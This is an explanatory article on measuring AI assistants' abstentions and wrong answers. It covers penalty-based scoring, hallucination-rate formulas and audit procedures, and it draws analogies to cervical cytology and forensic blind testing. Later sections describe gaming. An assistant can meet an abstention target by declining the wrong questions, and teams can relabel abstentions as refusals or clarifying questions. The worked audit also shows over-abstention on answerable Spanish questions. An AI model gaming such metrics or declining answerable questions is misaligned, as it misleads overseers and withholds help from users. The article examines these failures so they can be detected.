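The check removed more wrong answers than right ones from every model. GPT-5 gave 30 fewer wrong answers and 7 fewer right ones. But accuracy fell for all four models, from 0.71 to 0.61 for Gemini 3 Pro, so a developer who wanted to rank high on a leaderboard would leave the check out.

Kalai and colleagues then repeated the test with an open rubric, telling the models with each question how the answer would be scored. With an error penalty of L = 1, the check raised every model's score.

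| Model | No penalty: alone | No penalty: with check | L = 1: alone | L = 1: with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The check also raised the scores when there was no penalty, but only because the researchers changed it. Declining can't raise a score under that rule, so they had the model choose the better of its two answers. The first two columns therefore show that a developer who knows the scoring rules can use a second answer in whatever way raises the score, not that an assistant can decline more often and still gain accuracy.

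The first table also helps explain why every model scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9 without the check. At a penalty of 3, Gemini 3 Pro's original answers to 100 questions earn 71 − 3 × 28 = −13 points. With the check, the score is 61 − 3 × 9 = 34.

Stating the rules also makes accuracy a fairer comparison, because models differ in how often they guess when they aren't told the rules. Before the researchers mentioned scoring, GPT-5 led Claude Opus 4.5 by 12 percentage points. When they told both models to make their best guess, the lead shrank to 4 points because Claude answered the third of the questions it had been declining.

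The same thing happened with two smaller OpenAI models, and this time their ranking by correct answers changed. Without a stated scoring rule, o4-mini got 20.6% of the questions right, got 76.8% wrong and declined 2.6%, while GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right, got 20.8% wrong and declined 63.2%. (These figures come from new runs, so they differ slightly from OpenAI's figures for similar models given earlier.) When the researchers told the models that only correct answers would receive credit, GPT-5-mini declined just 1.5% and got 21.8% right, compared with 20.2% for o4-mini.

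This second run also helps to show whether GPT-5-mini had declined the right questions. In this run, the model attempted about 62 more questions in every 100 and got about 6 more right. If its other answers stayed much the same, it was right on only about 9% of the questions it had previously declined. Answering with a 9% chance of being right is worthwhile only if L is below about 0.1, so declining those questions was sensible unless mistakes do almost no harm. Developers can run this test on any model by asking the questions twice.

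As Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, real users rarely state a confidence threshold. A test that states one measures whether a model can adjust its caution when told to, but not whether it will, without being told, take more care with a question about a lift's weight limit than with one about an acronym. A test without stated rules is closer to ordinary use. Graders could apply a penalty suited to each question, but they would first have to agree on how serious each mistake was. It makes sense to run both kinds of test and publish the results separately.

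Scoring answers only as right, wrong or declined also leaves no category for hedged answers such as "I would guess 1962". If graders treat this as an ordinary answer, the model gets no credit for the warning. If they treat it as declining, a model can hedge every answer and never be marked wrong. A developer who wants the assistant to flag doubtful answers needs to count flagged answers separately and check how often they are right.

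### What to divide the wrong answers by

AA-Omniscience, a test of 6,000 questions on 42 topics from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, does penalise errors. Its main index, which runs from −100 to 100, adds a point for a correct answer, subtracts one for a wrong answer and gives nothing for declining. This is the same as setting L to 1, which implies a threshold of 50%.

The test also gives each model a "hallucination rate". Artificial Analysis calculates this by dividing the number of wrong answers by the number of questions the model did not answer correctly, including those it declined. The rate therefore measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give a right one. It is easy to mistake this for the share of the model's answers that are wrong.

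The two measures can differ widely. Applied to the SimpleQA results above, Artificial Analysis's formula gives GPT-5-mini a rate of 25% (20.8/84.0) and o4-mini a rate of 97% (76.8/79.4). Of the answers they gave, 57% and 79% were wrong, respectively. Most of GPT-5-mini's answers were wrong, so its 25% rate does not mean that three in four were right.

An invented pair of models shows how the choice of measure affects a comparison. Each model receives the same 100 questions.

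| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 50 | 85 |
| Wrong | 5 | 10 |
| Declined | 45 | 5 |
| Wrong answers as a share of questions not answered correctly | 10% | 67% |
| Error rate among answers | 9% | 11% |

B gives 35 more correct answers than A, and its answers are only slightly more likely to be wrong. Yet B looks almost seven times as bad as A under Artificial Analysis's formula.

The formula can even give a model a worse score after it improves. Suppose B's developer adds some missing facts, and B now correctly answers four of the five questions it used to decline. It has 89 right answers, 10 wrong ones and one abstention. The number of wrong answers hasn't changed, but the rate rises from 67% to 91% (10/11) because the denominator has four fewer abstentions. The measure is useful for studying a model's tendency to bluff, but it is a poor guide to which model to use.

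A score that includes the error penalty, L, is more helpful for that decision. Over the 100 questions, A earns 50 − 5L points and B earns 85 − 10L.

| Error penalty (L) | Threshold | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 50 | 85 |
| 1 | 50% | 45 | 75 |
| 3 | 75% | 35 | 55 |
| 7 | 87.5% | 15 | 15 |
| 9 | 90% | 5 | −5 |

B is better if L is below 7, and A is better if L is above 7, because B's extra answers are 35 right and 5 wrong, or seven right for each wrong one. If declining a question also loses d points, the scores are equal when L is 7 + 8d. With d at 0.6, as in the earlier example, B is better until L reaches 11.8.

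The comparison at high penalties may still be unfair to B, because its instructions did not mention them. Suppose B can rank its answers by confidence, and withholding the 40 least certain removes 33 right answers and 7 wrong ones. That leaves 52 right and 3 wrong, which scores higher than A at every penalty. A developer should therefore check whether B can be made more cautious before choosing A for high-stakes work. The developer could try an open rubric or a confidence filter outside the model.

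### A template for reporting the results

A useful report starts with the three counts for each type of question. The table below shows results for an invented assistant that was asked 1,000 questions without being told of any penalty. For questions with no straightforward answer, a reply counts as right if it identifies the problem, for example by correcting a false premise or asking which of two places the user means. A bare "I don't know" counts as declining, and an answer that ignores the problem counts as wrong. The last three columns show the average score per question.

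| Question type | Questions | Right | Wrong | Declined | Error rate among answers | L = 1 | L = 3 | L = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common facts | 400 | 372 | 12 | 16 | 3% | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.66 |
| Obscure facts | 300 | 120 | 60 | 120 | 33% | 0.20 | −0.20 | −1.40 |
| Underspecified | 150 | 60 | 63 | 27 | 51% | −0.02 | −0.86 | −3.38 |
| False premise | 100 | 61 | 27 | 12 | 31% | 0.34 | −0.20 | −1.82 |
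| Answer unknown to anyone | 50 | 27 | 8 | 15 | 23% | 0.38 | 0.06 | −0.90 |
| All | 1,000 | 640 | 170 | 190 | 21% | 0.47 | 0.13 | −0.89 |

If L is 3, the total score of 0.13 suggests that the assistant is slightly better than one that never answers. The rows show that it is very good on common facts and would do better to decline every question about obscure facts. They also show that the developer should start with underspecified questions, which produce more wrong answers than any other type despite being only 15% of the test.

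The total also depends on how many questions of each type the developer chose to include. If 80% of real users' questions were about common facts and the other types kept their relative shares, the average score at L = 3 would be 0.60 instead of 0.13. Anyone with the separate rows can recalculate the total for their own users' mix of questions, so a hospital and a quiz website could correctly draw opposite conclusions from the same report.

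The three scores in each row apply different penalties to the same set of answers. To find out whether the assistant adapts to the penalty, the developer has to rerun the test with each penalty stated in the prompt and report the three counts for every run. If the assistant declines 19% of the questions at both L = 1 and L = 9, stating the penalty has not changed how often it answers.

Each error rate needs a confidence interval that accounts for related questions. Cuellar and colleagues reanalyzed a study that used 37 guns to produce cartridge cases. The published interval for the false identification rate ended at 1.6%, but it ignored that some guns might leave marks that are harder to tell apart. When they allowed for this, the interval extended to at least 18%. Similarly, if a developer writes 300 questions from 20 documents, the effective sample size may be much closer to 20 than to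 300.

The last part of the report gives the reasons for the abstentions. In the invented test, the assistant declined 136 answerable questions about common or obscure facts. Suppose it lacked the fact in 92 cases, its search tool timed out in 25, it wrongly called the question ambiguous in 11, and it classed the question as harmful in 8. Only the 92 cases provide much evidence of whether it recognises the limits of its knowledge. The 11 are misreadings of the question, which a more lenient threshold may not correct. The 8 are refusals and should be counted in a separate column.

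The 25 time-outs are like scans that failed for technical reasons. The bladder researchers left out five such scans, but only after finding that the failures were unrelated to whether the patient had cancer. They still reported how many there were and why. A developer can do the same if the search tool failed at random. If it failed mostly on obscure facts, leaving out those questions would make the test easier, so the developer should repair the tool and ask the questions again.

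## Auditing an assistant's declined answers in use

A developer's tests cover only the questions the developer thought to include, and people will ask other questions once the assistant is in use. The questions it declines are the hardest to check because there is no answer to grade. Laboratories that screen for cervical cancer have the same difficulty with "atypical squamous cells", the uncertain category described earlier, and have monitored how often they use it for more than 20 years.

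### Counting "atypical" results

A laboratory divides its number of atypical results by its number of definitely abnormal ones (precancerous lesions and cancers). If 4% of its cases are atypical and 3% are definitely abnormal, the ratio is 1.3. A high ratio suggests that staff are calling normal cells atypical. A low ratio suggests that they are classifying borderline cells as definitely normal or abnormal.

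US federal regulations (eCFR) require laboratories to count their results by diagnosis every year. Laboratories must also compare each reader's record with their overall figures and document the reasons for any discrepancy. Before patients get their results, a qualified person must review at least 10% of the cases that technicians read as negative, so the checks cover definite results as well as uncertain ones.

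The College of American Pathologists (CAP), which accredits laboratories, supplies figures for comparison. Henry and Roberson (2023) give median ratios for 2021 of 1.5 for conventional smears, and of 2.0 for ThinPrep and 1.8 for SurePath, which both collect the cells in liquid. *Benchmarking data for laboratory use in QA* (Lane 2010) gives medians across all methods of 1.4 for 2003 and 1.5 for 2006. A laboratory with an outlying ratio must address it and take corrective action when appropriate (Roberson and Tabbara 2022).

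What counts as an outlier is less clear. *Evaluation of the Oncogenic Human Papillomavirus DNA Test with Liquid-Based Cytology*, a Belgian study, cites two limits from earlier research. A ratio above 3 may mean that staff overuse the category, and one below 1.5 may mean that they miss lesions. But the median for conventional smears is 1.5, so the lower limit would cast doubt on about half the laboratories that use them. That limit came from a study of technicians, who screen slides before a pathologist gives the final result. *The Role of Monitoring Interpretive Rates, Concordance Between Cytotechnologist and Pathologist Interpretations* (Clary, Davey and colleagues, 2013) reports that technicians normally have higher ratios.

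Small laboratories also have too few cases to measure this ratio precisely. If one reads 500 cases in a year and reports 20 as atypical and 10 as definitely abnormal, its ratio is 2.0, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.9 to 4.8. The laboratory can't tell whether it overuses the atypical category, underuses it or neither. Clary and colleagues note that some laboratories use a rolling 12 months of data, which helps more than reacting to each month's figure.

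A normal ratio doesn't prove that the readings are right. *Surrogate indicators of sensitivity in gynecologic cytology* (2009) compared technicians' ratios with the share of abnormal cases they found. In a period when the laboratory found 85% of abnormal cases, technicians with higher ratios tended to find more (the correlation was 0.67). Among 11 technicians chosen so that the group found 95% overall, the correlation was about zero. Some of that drop is expected, because choosing good performers leaves less variation to explain. Still, the ratio seems more useful for identifying weak technicians than for ranking good ones.

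### Checking uncertain results with another test

Laboratories can learn more from the HPV test described earlier, which many women with atypical results have. Normally, about 40% to 50% of them test positive. If only 15% of a pathologist's atypical cases are positive, the pathologist is probably calling many normal cells atypical. If 80% are positive, the pathologist is probably calling some definite lesions atypical.

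Cibas, Zou and colleagues (2008), in *Using the Rate of Positive High-Risk HPV Test Results for ASC-US*, reviewed both figures for nine pathologists at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. In 2005 their ratios ranged from 0.99 to 4.02, and the share of their atypical cases that tested positive from 31.5% to 54.6%. The two figures were only slightly correlated, so each added information. A pathologist with a high ratio and few positives is probably overusing the category. One with a high ratio and many positives may be hesitating over real lesions and needs different advice.

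Cibas and colleagues found the two figures useful as feedback for pathologists, but the differences between pathologists didn't shrink much. In 2006 the ratios still ranged from 0.82 to 3.68, and positive rates spanned a wider range than the year before.

The expected rate also depends on the patients. *HPV test result monitoring of different Bethesda categories in gynaecologic cytology* (Goyal, Street and colleagues, 2018) found that 41% to 49% of atypical cases were HPV-positive in women under 30, compared with 32% in women of 30 and over. A pathologist whose samples come mostly from older women could look too cautious for that reason alone.

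Goyal and colleagues also looked at cases the pathologists had called normal. Among the six pathologists, excluding one outlier, those with lower ratios had more positive tests among their "normal" cases. They may have been calling borderline cells normal, which a check of only the atypical cases would miss.

The ratio was supposed to be fair to laboratories with different patients, because a high-risk population produces more atypical results and more definite lesions. *ASC/SIL Ratio Benchmarks Should be Stratified by Human Papillomavirus Status* (2024) shows that the ratio still depends on which patients a laboratory tests. One laboratory had a ratio of 3.00 overall, 2.24 for women with the virus and 8.19 for women without it. Suppose two other laboratories apply the same standards as that one. If 90% of the first one's definite lesions are in women with the virus, its overall ratio will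 be about 2.8. If the second one's share is 60%, its ratio will be about 4.6, and it may have to explain the higher figure even though its standards are the same.

The study therefore proposes separate benchmarks by virus status. CAP has made a smaller change. CAP Today reports that the required statistics now cover only screening cases and exclude smears that a laboratory reads because the woman has already tested positive for the virus.

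### Test cases disguised as real ones

Forensic laboratories have to test their examiners regularly, but the examiners usually know which cases are tests. In blind testing, the laboratory adds mock cases to the ordinary workload without telling the examiners. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes how the Houston Forensic Science Center does this in six fields, including toxicology, fingerprints and firearms.

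For a mock firearms case, quality staff fire the guns and package the bullets and cartridge cases as the police would. They often mark the items with ultraviolet ink, which the examiners can't see, to track which gun fired what. Neuman, Hundl and colleagues (2022), in *Blind testing in firearms*, report on 51 such cases between 2015 and 2021. The examiners made no false identifications and no false eliminations, but they answered "inconclusive" in 225 (43%) of the 529 comparisons that had a definite true answer. (The published figure of 40.3% also counts 29 unusable items.) The inconclusive rate was 74% when the guns were different and 31% when they were the same.

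The laboratory deliberately chose difficult material, so these aren't the rates in real casework, but they do show where examiners hesitate. Examiners reached an inconclusive result 62% of the time with bullets and 22% of the time with cartridge cases. Their experience and training made no clear difference.

One examiner reported 86 inconclusive results in 148 comparisons. Neuman and colleagues attribute high rates like this to the number of cases and bullets an examiner had received, but that explains only part of the result. At the laboratory's average rates for bullets and cartridge cases, this examiner would have had about 59 inconclusive results. The examiner also had an unusually large share of pairs from different guns, which narrows the gap further, and comparisons within a case are related. A developer comparing two groups of users should make the same kind of adjustment, because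 one group may ask harder questions.

Undark (2026) reports that examiners appeared to choose "inconclusive" more often when they knew a case was a test, which makes sense because that answer avoids the risk of an error. Open tests can therefore make examiners look more cautious than they are in casework.

Open tests can also leave it unclear whether an inconclusive answer was reasonable. In one commercial test, 48% to 49% of examiners answered "inconclusive" on three of the four items, according to the *PTRC Final Report* (2024) from AFTE, the examiners' professional association. AFTE wants laboratories to correct inappropriate inconclusive answers, but *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* objects that it doesn't explain how to recognise one.

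Blind tests check a laboratory's equipment as well as its staff. CSAFE's *Latent Print Quality in Blind Proficiency Testing* (2025) summarises a study of 376 fingerprints that Houston's quality staff put into mock cases. Examiners made no false matches, and missed only two true ones when the database search returned the right candidate. But they reported no match for 41% of the prints, even though the source was in the database. The search had put the right person in its top ten only 41.7% of the time. Giving examiners two prints to compare would not have revealed this problem.

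People can also be too slow to admit doubt when prints are poor. Inconclusive results rose from 4.5% for good prints to 16.7% for the poorest, but false reports of no match rose from 28% to 52%.

### A procedure for assistants

An assistant's developer can adapt all these checks, starting with a log of abstentions. For each one, the log should record the reason, topic, language, model version, confidence score and the answer that the assistant withheld. The withheld answer is the most important entry because the developer can grade it, whereas laboratories have to infer what a pathologist would have decided if "atypical" hadn't been available.

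The log will omit some abstentions if a program has to detect them from the wording. *AbstentionBench* (2025) checked its automatic detector against 300 responses that people had labelled as full abstentions, partial abstentions or answers. A developer needs a similar check, particularly for replies that express doubt but still answer.

The audit should include random samples of both answered and declined questions. Experts, or a system with better search tools, then try to answer the declined ones. Suppose experts can answer 70 of 100 declined questions, and the assistant's withheld answer was right for 25 of those 70. If the assistant is meant to answer only when it is at least 75% likely to be right, it was right to decline most of these questions, but better sources might let it answer up to 45 more correctly.

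The share of withheld answers that were right serves the same purpose as the HPV test. If the confidence scores are well calibrated, this share should be close to the average confidence of the withheld answers. It shouldn't be zero, because an assistant with a 75% threshold will withhold many answers that have a 40% or 60% chance of being right. The average confidence gives each developer a benchmark based on its own users' questions, which avoids the dispute over laboratories with different patients.

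Graders shouldn't know whether the assistant gave or withheld an answer. Terven and colleagues hid this kind of information when they checked their automatic grading, but ChatGPT proposed each label before one person reviewed it. Having two people label the answers separately would provide better evidence.

Even careful reviewers miss errors. *Surrogate indicators of sensitivity in gynecologic cytology* cites a trial in which people who reread "negative" slides caught only 30% of the missed cases that were atypical or worse, and none of those with more serious changes. A developer can measure how often its own reviewers miss errors by including some answers known to be wrong among those they check.

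The answer key can be wrong too. *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026) rechecked AbstentionBench and found 32.5% of one subset suspicious, because many questions that were supposed to lack essential information could still be answered. Another question was whether the model would help a friend unload a van full of stolen art, with only A or B allowed as answers. Four models refused to help, but the correct response according to the key was to abstain.

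The developer can test the whole system by sending test questions through the ordinary interface, written the way users write and mixed in with real traffic. Some should have known answers and others should be unanswerable. As in Houston, a failure may turn out to come from another part of the system, such as the search tool, rather than from the model.

The developer should compare results by language, topic and user group, because declining more can lower the total error rate while raising it for a minority. The developer should also repeat the audit after every model update. Cytology laboratories have made similar checks when introducing new equipment. *Use of the ThinPrep® Imaging System does not alter the frequency* describes a laboratory that tracked its HPV-positive rate while it introduced computer-assisted screening. The laboratory's rate of atypical results stayed about the same.

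### A worked audit

Suppose a city council's assistant answers questions in English and Spanish. In one month it answers 80,000 questions and declines 20,000 because its confidence is below 75%, the threshold for L = 3. The developer grades a random sample of 400 given answers and another of 400 withheld answers.

| Sample | Size | Right | Share right | 95% confidence interval | Average score if answered (L = 3) |
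|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declined, English | 300 | 60 | 20% | 16% to 25% | −2.20 |
| Declined, Spanish | 100 | 80 | 80% | 71% to 87% | 0.20 |
| Answered, housing benefit | 100 | 62 | 62% | 52% to 72% | −0.52 |
| Answered, other topics | 300 | 294 | 98% | 96% to 99% | 0.92 |

The assistant seems to be declining Spanish questions that it can answer, a problem that doesn't show in the total. Overall, 35% of the withheld answers were right, with a margin of error of about 5 percentage points, which is well below 75%. But 80% of the withheld Spanish answers were right, while the assistant's average confidence in them was only 45%. On the English ones, its average confidence was 22%, close to the actual 20%.

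The developer can't yet be sure that answering the Spanish questions would be better, because the interval includes 75%. About 5,000 of the month's declined questions were in Spanish. Answering them would have added about 4,000 right answers and 1,000 wrong ones, a gain of 1,000 points. Given the margin of error, the result could range from a loss of about 800 points to a gain of about 2,500. If the developer grades 400 Spanish abstentions and 80% are again right, the interval will run from 76% to 84%, which is high enough to justify a change.

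The confidence scores for Spanish should be recalibrated, because lowering the threshold for everyone would also release English answers that are mostly wrong.

The housing benefit answers have the opposite problem. Their interval is entirely below 75%, so the assistant would have done better to decline these questions as a group. Auditors who checked only the declined questions would have missed this.

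The reviewers found 44 wrong answers among the 400 that users received. If they caught 30 of 40 planted errors, they probably missed about a quarter of the real ones too, and the true number is probably nearer 59. This assumes that the planted errors were about as hard to spot as the real ones. The intervals also assume that the questions are unrelated, which wouldn't hold if many of the Spanish questions were about the same school closure.

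### What developers and evaluators publish

The figures from OpenAI and Artificial Analysis described earlier come mostly from fixed sets of test questions. OpenAI's figures on deceptive responses in samples of user traffic are closer to an audit, but they concern what the model told users and can't show whether it withheld good answers. None of these figures would have revealed the problem with Spanish in the worked audit. To reveal it, a developer would have to publish the number of abstentions by reason and language, and the share of withheld answers that were right, with a margin of error for each.

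### When the abstention rate becomes a target

A laboratory with 40 atypical results and 20 definite abnormal ones has a ratio of 2.0. It can lower the ratio to 1.5 by calling 10 of the atypical cases normal, or by calling 4 of them lesions. Neither change requires reading slides more accurately, and calling atypical cases normal could leave women with untreated lesions. Clary and colleagues warn that too much emphasis on a low ratio could make laboratories miss more disease. They cite a trial in which several laboratories with ratios of 1.5 or less found fewer than half of the moderate or more serious lesions.

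An assistant can easily meet a target abstention rate by declining the wrong questions. Suppose users ask 800 easy questions, on which the assistant is right 98% of the time, and 200 hard ones, on which it is right 30% of the time. The developer wants it to decline 20% of all questions. It can meet that target exactly by declining all the hard questions, which leaves 784 right answers and 16 wrong ones, or by declining 200 easy ones, which leaves 648 right answers and 152 wrong ones.

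A target can also change what gets counted as an abstention. A team that has to reduce the number of abstentions could have the assistant ask a pointless clarifying question or give a vague answer instead. A team that has to keep low the share of withheld answers that were correct could log some of those cases as refusals. Auditors can catch this by sampling from all replies, however they were logged, and by having someone outside the team choose the sample.

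In Clary and colleagues' survey, 59% of those who answered a follow-up question wanted laboratories to tell each person their own rates confidentially. A few worried about the effects of managers using the rates to decide pay rises. A developer could likewise use the abstention rate to decide where to look for problems. It could then judge the team by the assistant's score on unannounced questions, calculated with an error penalty that the team didn't choose.
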